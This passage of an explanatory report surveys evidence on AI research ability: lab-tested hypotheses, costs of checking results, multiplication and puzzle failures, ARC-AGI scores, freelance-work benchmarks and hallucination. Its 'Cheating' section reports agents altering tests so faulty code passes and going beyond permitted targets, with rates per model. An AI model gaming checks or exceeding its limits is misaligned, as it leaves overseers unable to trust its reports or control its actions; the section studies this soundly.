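In biology, testing a model's hypothesis may require an experiment. Kosmos, a system from Edison Scientific, takes research as far as existing data allow. Given a dataset and a broad goal, it spends up to 12 hours alternating between analysing the data, reading papers and forming hypotheses. On average, it executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers per run. Its agents share a structured record of their findings, which keeps them working towards the same goal.

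*Kosmos* (2025) presents seven discoveries made by the system it describes. Four were new, and three matched findings that other scientists had already made but that the system had not read. The matches are good evidence because the scientists had reached their results separately. But independent scientists who checked statements from the system's reports judged only 79.4% of them accurate, so such a report is a useful source of leads but not yet a correct paper.

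Laboratory tests have confirmed a few hypotheses from AI systems. In May 2025, the research organization FutureHouse described Robin, a group of agents that looked for treatments for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin proposed helping certain retinal cells clear away debris and suggested drugs that might do this. People ran the experiments, and Robin analysed the data and proposed the next round. Ripasudil, an existing glaucoma drug, increased the clearing of debris in cultured cells.

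Google and Yale University trained C2S-Scale, a language model with 27 billion parameters, on data about individual cells. In October 2025 they announced that it had predicted that the drug silmitasertib would make tumour cells more visible to the immune system, but only when a low level of interferon, a signalling protein, was present. Tests on human cells confirmed that the combination worked. Google reported that its smaller models could not detect this conditional effect.

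People had chosen the goal in both cases, and success in a lab dish is far from a treatment. A single prediction that only the largest model made is also weak evidence of a size threshold, because which of several models learns a skill can depend on chance. But these were untested claims about the real world, and the experiments could have refuted them.

### The cost of checking an answer

Epoch AI found that the recent speed-up in AI progress appeared mainly on measures of programming and mathematics. Developers have concentrated on these subjects, where programs can check answers automatically. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks without such checks.

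Research fields differ greatly in how someone can tell that a result is right.

| Result | How someone checks it |
|---|---|
| Formal proof | A small program checks every step |
| Faster code | Run it, time it and test the output |
| Physics calculation | An expert repeats it, often in about a day |
| Machine-learning experiment | Rerun the code, then judge whether the results support the claim |
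| Biological hypothesis | Carry out laboratory experiments |
| Choice of research question | Rely on people's judgement, sometimes for years |

Expensive checks weaken the strategy of making many attempts and keeping the few that work. If an attempt costs g, checking it costs c and a fraction p of attempts succeed, the average cost of finding one success is

(g + c) / p.

If an attempt costs $3 and one in a hundred succeeds, each success costs $300 when checking is free. If each check is an experiment costing $5,000, a success costs about $500,000. Raising the success rate to one in two would cut that to about $10,000. A laboratory scientist therefore gains much more from a model with good judgement than from one that produces more ideas.

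The need to check results also limits what a model can learn. METR's staff can probably judge one proposed test fairly quickly, but DeepSeek's R1-Zero needed about 5.3 million scored attempts. If a person scored each one for $50, the scoring alone would cost $265 million. This may be one reason models remained weak at designing tests, even though reading a design takes far less time than running a biology experiment.

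Models can become good at a field even when its results are hard to check, because they can learn the skills it requires elsewhere. GPT-6 Astra solved physics problems that take an expert a day to verify, and it had probably learned much of the necessary reasoning from mathematics and code. It is less clear whether judgement about which research questions to pursue can also carry over, since mathematics and programming problems usually come with the question already chosen.

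## Tests that stayed hard as models grew

Anyone can check a multiplication or a sequence of moves in a puzzle, so grading these tasks doesn't depend on opinion. For years, models that wrote fluent essays failed simple tasks like these. Giving the same test to several generations of models can show why they began to pass. If bigger models keep failing but one succeeds once it can write out its steps, size was not the main limitation.

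### Multiplication

GPT-3 got 29% of two-digit multiplications right in 2020. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 got 59% right when both numbers had three digits, but only 4% when both had four. It almost always failed with longer numbers.

Researchers trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplications. It became nearly perfect at the problem sizes in its training data but failed at larger ones, even when the training included worked solutions. One run, which cost $50,000, continued long after the scores had levelled off, and the model still could not multiply longer numbers.

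Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models were matching fragments they had seen before, which is close to what Yudkowsky meant by a shallow system. The researchers drew each calculation as a network of small steps (products of two digits, carries and sums) and searched the training problems for pieces of that network. Pieces of the problems the model got right appeared in training much more often than pieces of those it got wrong. The model usually performed single steps correctly but went wrong when combining them. When it multiplied four-digit by two-digit numbers, 82.3% of its correct answers followed working that contained a mistake, so it had probably recalled some of those answers.

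Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, traced the difficulty of multiplication to the training method. They trained small transformers to multiply four-digit numbers without writing out intermediate steps. The last digit of the answer depends on one product of two digits, but the fourth from the right depends on ten such products. A model with 2 layers and another with 12 both learned some of the outer digits but never the middle ones, and got under 1% of answers right.

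The researchers then included written steps in the 2-layer model's training, such as 12 × 34 = 48 + 360 = 408, and removed a few more of them in each round until only the question and answer remained. The model reached 100%, which showed that two layers were enough. Ordinary training had not found the right parameters, and using 12 layers had made no difference. Much larger models can do better than these ordinarily trained ones, at least with training aimed at arithmetic. Bai and colleagues cite one with 2 billion parameters that reached 95%.

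Some newer models can multiply much longer numbers. *LLM Mental Math* (sanand0, 2025) informally tested dozens of models on seven multiplications, the hardest with two nine-digit numbers. No model solved that one in May 2025, but in June 2026 GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each got all seven right five times out of five. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because in 2025 the marking program had rounded the 18-digit answer to the hardest problem and could have rejected a correct response.

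Other models still fail when multiplying fairly short numbers. Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, tested several model families, including some from 2025, on multiplication problems given as text, images and speech. They measured difficulty by multiplying the total number of digits by the number of nonzero digits, so 47 × 36 scores 16 and two five-digit numbers without zeros score 100. Above 100, accuracy was often close to zero. The models read the numbers almost perfectly in every format, so the errors came from the calculation.

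A model that can run a program is no longer weak at multiplication, because the computer does the calculation. Models that have to work out the answer themselves are still weak at it, but now only with longer numbers.

### Puzzles with many moves

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported a similar failure in models trained to reason at length. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, they used four puzzles that they could make longer without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution with n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for 5 disks, 255 for 8 and 1,023 for 10.

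Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the 5-disk puzzle almost every time but began to fail at 8 disks. On all four puzzles, every reasoning model reached a size beyond which it solved almost nothing. Close to that size, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of room for more. Putting the solution method in the prompt did not help, so finding a method was not their only difficulty.

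Many people took this as proof that the models could not really reason. Communications of the ACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* points out that Herbert Simon solved the Tower of Hanoi with AI in 1957. It also acknowledges that the argument is weaker because many people make mistakes with 8 disks too.

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply written mostly by Claude Opus, Lawsen blamed the tests. Another of the puzzles, River Crossing, involves pairs of people crossing a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. It has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, yet Apple had counted models as failing these versions. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) repeated some of the experiments, confirmed this error, and found that models could solve River Crossing with over 100 pairs when a solution existed.

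Lawsen's argument about output limits is weaker. At about 10 tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens fits a full solution for up to 12 disks, and 8 disks need only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen accepts that the failures began well below the limit and suggests that the models cut their answers short. One model wrote that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. When Lawsen asked for a program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens. But Lawsen ran few trials, and the program is a textbook exercise that a model could have memorized.

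The Decoder reports that in the repeat experiments, splitting the Tower of Hanoi into smaller parts worked for 2025 models with up to 7 disks but failed with 8 or more. Apple had found much the same.

#### Why long tasks fail

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether models can carry out a plan when they don't have to devise it. They gave each model a list of words with a number for each, then named one word at a time and asked for the running total. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and errors are independent, the number of steps it can complete half the time is

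H = ln(0.5) / ln(p).

If errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. At 99.9% accuracy, the same chance extends to 693 steps, and at 99.99% to 6,931. An improvement of less than one percentage point can therefore let a model complete a task ten times as long.

Bigger models completed many more steps, even though all but the smallest were almost perfect on the first step. This is good evidence that scale helps, because the task required no extra knowledge or planning. But the biggest model tested, with 32 billion parameters, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 steps when it had to answer without written reasoning.

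Accuracy also got worse as a task went on. When the researchers put wrong totals earlier in the conversation, models made more mistakes later, perhaps because pretraining teaches them to continue a text in the same manner. Making the model bigger didn't fix this, but training it to reason at length did. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could not complete four steps in a single reply. R1, its reasoning version, completed over 100, Claude 4 Sonnet completed 432, and GPT-5 completed more than 2,100.

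Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, explain why a gradual weakness can look like a sudden collapse. They suppose that attention picks up a little noise from each token, that the noise accumulates, and that the model makes a mistake once the total crosses a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate r and the number of directions in which the model could plausibly go wrong. With two such directions, the accuracy on a task of length c is

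1 − e^(−1/(r·c²)).

| Length of task | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy if r = 0.001 | over 99.9% | 92% | 67% | 33% | 10% |

The model's accuracy falls from almost perfect at length 10 to one in three at length 50, though the model is the same. Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks, including addition and the Tower of Hanoi, with about 200,000 prompts. It fitted most of the results well but failed completely in one case. The good fit counts against the idea that models lose the ability to reason beyond some length, and against the claim by Dziri and colleagues that transformers are inherently bad at combining steps.

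If small errors are the problem, checking each step should solve it. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that completed the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The system gave each move to separate copies of a model and accepted an answer once it was k votes ahead of any other. Suppose each copy is right 99% of the time, errors are independent, and all wrong copies give the same wrong answer. The chance that the wrong answer wins a move is then about (0.01/0.99)ᵏ. The whole run would succeed about a third of the time with k = 3 and about 99% of the time with k = 4.

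Language models have become much better at long puzzles. Making models bigger helped, having them write out their reasoning helped more, and voting on every step removed the problem for a task that people had already divided into simple moves. A scientific argument is harder to divide this way because the author often doesn't know the next step.

### ARC-AGI

François Chollet, an AI researcher, designed the ARC-AGI tests so that a model could not rely on having seen the puzzles before. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the first version's private puzzles. Every puzzle in the second version has been solved by at least two members of the public, though one person might not be able to solve them all.

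For years, bigger models made little progress on the first version. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024. GPT-4.5's much larger pretraining run raised the score to only about 10%. But o3, whose base model was about as good as GPT-4o's, reached 53%. Reinforcement learning and written reasoning accounted for most of o3's gain.

But o3 scored only about 3% on the second version, which came out in 2025. That December, the best entry in a contest run by ARC Prize, the foundation behind the tests, scored 24%. The table shows some later scores, in percent, from ARC Prize's *Results*.

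| Model | Date (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July | 97.5 | 92.5 | 7.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 97.5 | 90.4 | 30.2 |
| GPT-6 | September | 98.5 | 95.0 | 99.95 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | October | 94.5 | 78.1 | 5.8 |
| Inkling 2 Small | November | 96.5 | 81.7 | 2.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 98.5 | 93.8 | 97.7 |
| GPT-6.2 | November | 98.5 | 95.8 | 100 |

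The third version replaces the grids with short games without instructions. The player has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning, and scores higher for using fewer actions. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. By September, GPT-6 Astra had almost reached the maximum score.

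Part of that jump came from the *harness*, the program that connects a model to the game. In the standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes between moves. A second harness also preserves its hidden reasoning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores for Astra of 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the second. The lower score is probably the fairer comparison with GPT-5.5's, and it is still a very large improvement.

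Longer reasoning does not explain all of the improvement. With reasoning effort set to none, Astra still scored 35.2% with the standard harness and 96.7% with the other. It had also done far better than GPT-5.5 on ARC-AGI-2 without written reasoning. The model itself had also improved, whether from better pretraining, looped layers or both. This partly reverses the lesson of the first version, where a better base model had seemed to help very little.

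Astra also learned the games efficiently. On 96% of levels, it used fewer actions than the median for people who finished the level, based on ARC Prize's tests of about 500 members of the public. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient, even than an AI that could finish the games. The comparison isn't quite even, because Astra kept detailed notes in a shorthand it had made up, while the human players had no scratch pad.

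The best models have almost no weakness left on any of the three versions. ARC Prize does not take this as proof of general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and a definite goal, which scientists often lack.

### Paid freelance work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests AI agents on 240 freelance projects that clients had paid for, including animations, product designs, architectural plans and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours, and the mean was about 29 hours because some projects were very long. An agent gets the same instructions and files as the freelancer, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's.

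In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or about six. Many failures were basic, such as damaged files, missing parts and videos much shorter than the client had asked for. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

Fable 5.2 succeeded about twice as often as Opus 5.5, although it scored only 2 points higher on Anthropic's capability index. One possible reason is that a client rejects a project if any important part is bad. If a project has ten independent parts that must all be acceptable, success rates of 2.5%, 21% and 41.3% correspond to getting each part right about 69%, 86% and 92% of the time. A modest gain in reliability on each part could therefore double the number of usable projects.

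Models have improved quickly on this test, but a client who gave Fable 5.2 all 240 projects would still have to reject well over half of the results. The scores can't isolate how much of this improvement came from larger models, because training methods, tools and effort settings changed too.

### Invented facts

Language models often produce confident false statements, and pretraining itself encourages this. Suppose a text is about to give the birthday of someone absent from the model's training data. If the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, its loss on the date is ln 365, or 5.9. If it gives half of the probability to "unknown" and spreads the rest evenly over the dates, the loss rises to 6.6, because the text does contain a date. Pretraining therefore favours guessing a date over "unknown", and when the model generates text, it outputs one of those dates as if it were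 fact.

More training text helps only with facts that appear in it often enough. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training often fails to fix this, because most tests give no more credit for "I don't know" than for a wrong answer, so a model that always guesses scores higher than one that says "I don't know" when unsure. The paper suggests taking off points for errors. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, guessing raises a model's expected score only when it is more than 75% sure.

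OpenAI's results on SimpleQA show the effects of size and later training separately. GPT-4o answered 38.2% of the factual questions correctly and 61.8% wrongly, almost never declining to answer. GPT-4.5 also almost never declined, but it cut wrong answers to 37.1% by getting more questions right. Among smaller reasoning models, o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong. A small version of GPT-5 got about as many right (22%) but only 26% wrong, because it declined to answer the other 52%.

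### Cheating

Models also sometimes cheat, for example by changing a test so that faulty code passes. Reinforcement learning can teach this, because it strengthens any attempt that scores well, even one that didn't do what people wanted. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for AI agents across 25 scenarios in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The table lists them beside ARC Prize's scores.

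| Model | Runs in which it cheated | ARC-AGI-2 score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 95.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 93.8% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | not listed |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 89.2% |

The two strongest models cheated least, but capability doesn't explain the rest of the table. Gemini 3.8 Flash is much better than Grok 4.7 at the puzzles but cheated more often. OpenAI reports an even larger gap between two of its models on a test of whether a model goes beyond its permitted target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. GPT-5.6 already scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2, so the difference probably has more to do with how OpenAI trained the models than with their capability.

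Even a low rate of cheating matters in research, where a project may involve many experiments. An agent that cheats on 4.1% of experiments, independently each time, has an 88% chance of cheating on at least one of 50. At 0.8%, the chance is 33%. The risk in ordinary work is probably lower if Gray Swan chose situations that tempt a model to cheat.

### Do models generalize only near their training?

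Sceptics explain most of these failures in the same way. Kruer argues that models generalize well only within "a small neighborhood of the specific tasks they've been trained on". On this view, developers can teach a model almost any task that has a clear measure of success, but the model then fails or cheats when the task changes slightly. *A Bear Case*, a forum essay from 2025, similarly describes a model's abilities as separate points in the space of possible problems, each with a small area around it. It argues that models seem to generalize more widely than they do because people don't realize how many solutions are in the training data.

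Several results suggest that models tend to do best on problems like those they trained on. GPT-3 learned to multiply only numbers of the sizes it had practised. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but failed a solvable River Crossing puzzle that takes only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that it had seen fewer examples of River Crossing. Inkling 2 Small scores 82% on ARC-AGI-2 and 3% on ARC-AGI-3, so its skill with grids does not seem to carry over to games.

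The first scores on each version of ARC-AGI were bound to be low because the designers wanted puzzles that are easy for people and hard for current models. Those scores are therefore weaker evidence than they look. The time models took to master each version is more informative. It fell from about six years for the first version to a little over one year for the second and about six months for the third.

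GPT-6 Astra's results on the third version are the hardest for sceptics to explain. ARC Prize kept the test games private, and Astra had to work out each game's rules and goal by playing. Developers could have trained their models on similar games, including the public examples, so the format was probably familiar. But if any new game with unknown rules counts as "near" the training data, models can generalize quite far. Sceptics would need to say before the results come in how far is too far for a model to generalize, just as Yudkowsky's idea of depth is useful only with criteria fixed in advance.

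*A Bear Case* predicted that longer reasoning would not lead to mathematics "being solved", and said its other forecasts might fail if it did. Mathematics isn't solved, but the AI proofs of 2026 went far beyond what the essay expected. In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, Lunt (2025) forecast that by the end of 2027 AI would still not produce important scientific breakthroughs except by accident. If mathematics counts as science, the AI proofs about the Navier–Stokes equations and the Riemann hypothesis contradict that forecast. Lunt also expected AI to beat many video games it had never played, so success on ARC-AGI-3 does not count against Lunt's view.

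Kruer's best evidence comes from ordinary work. Software companies still hire engineers who would score far below the models on benchmarks, which suggests that the benchmarks don't measure something important. Fable 5.2's failure on most freelance projects suggests the same. Narrow generalization could explain that failure, but a model could also understand every part of an unfamiliar project and still fail because it makes one bad mistake somewhere in 30 hours of work.

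Two kinds of task can help to separate these explanations. A model that generalizes narrowly should fail short, unfamiliar tasks, while an unreliable one should fail long, familiar ones. The models that Sinha and colleagues tested in 2025 failed at long sums although they could do each step, so unreliability was a real problem. The best models of late 2026 do well on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games, which counts against narrow generalization as the main explanation for their remaining failures. Narrow generalization is still a good explanation for the failures of smaller models such as Inkling 2 Small.
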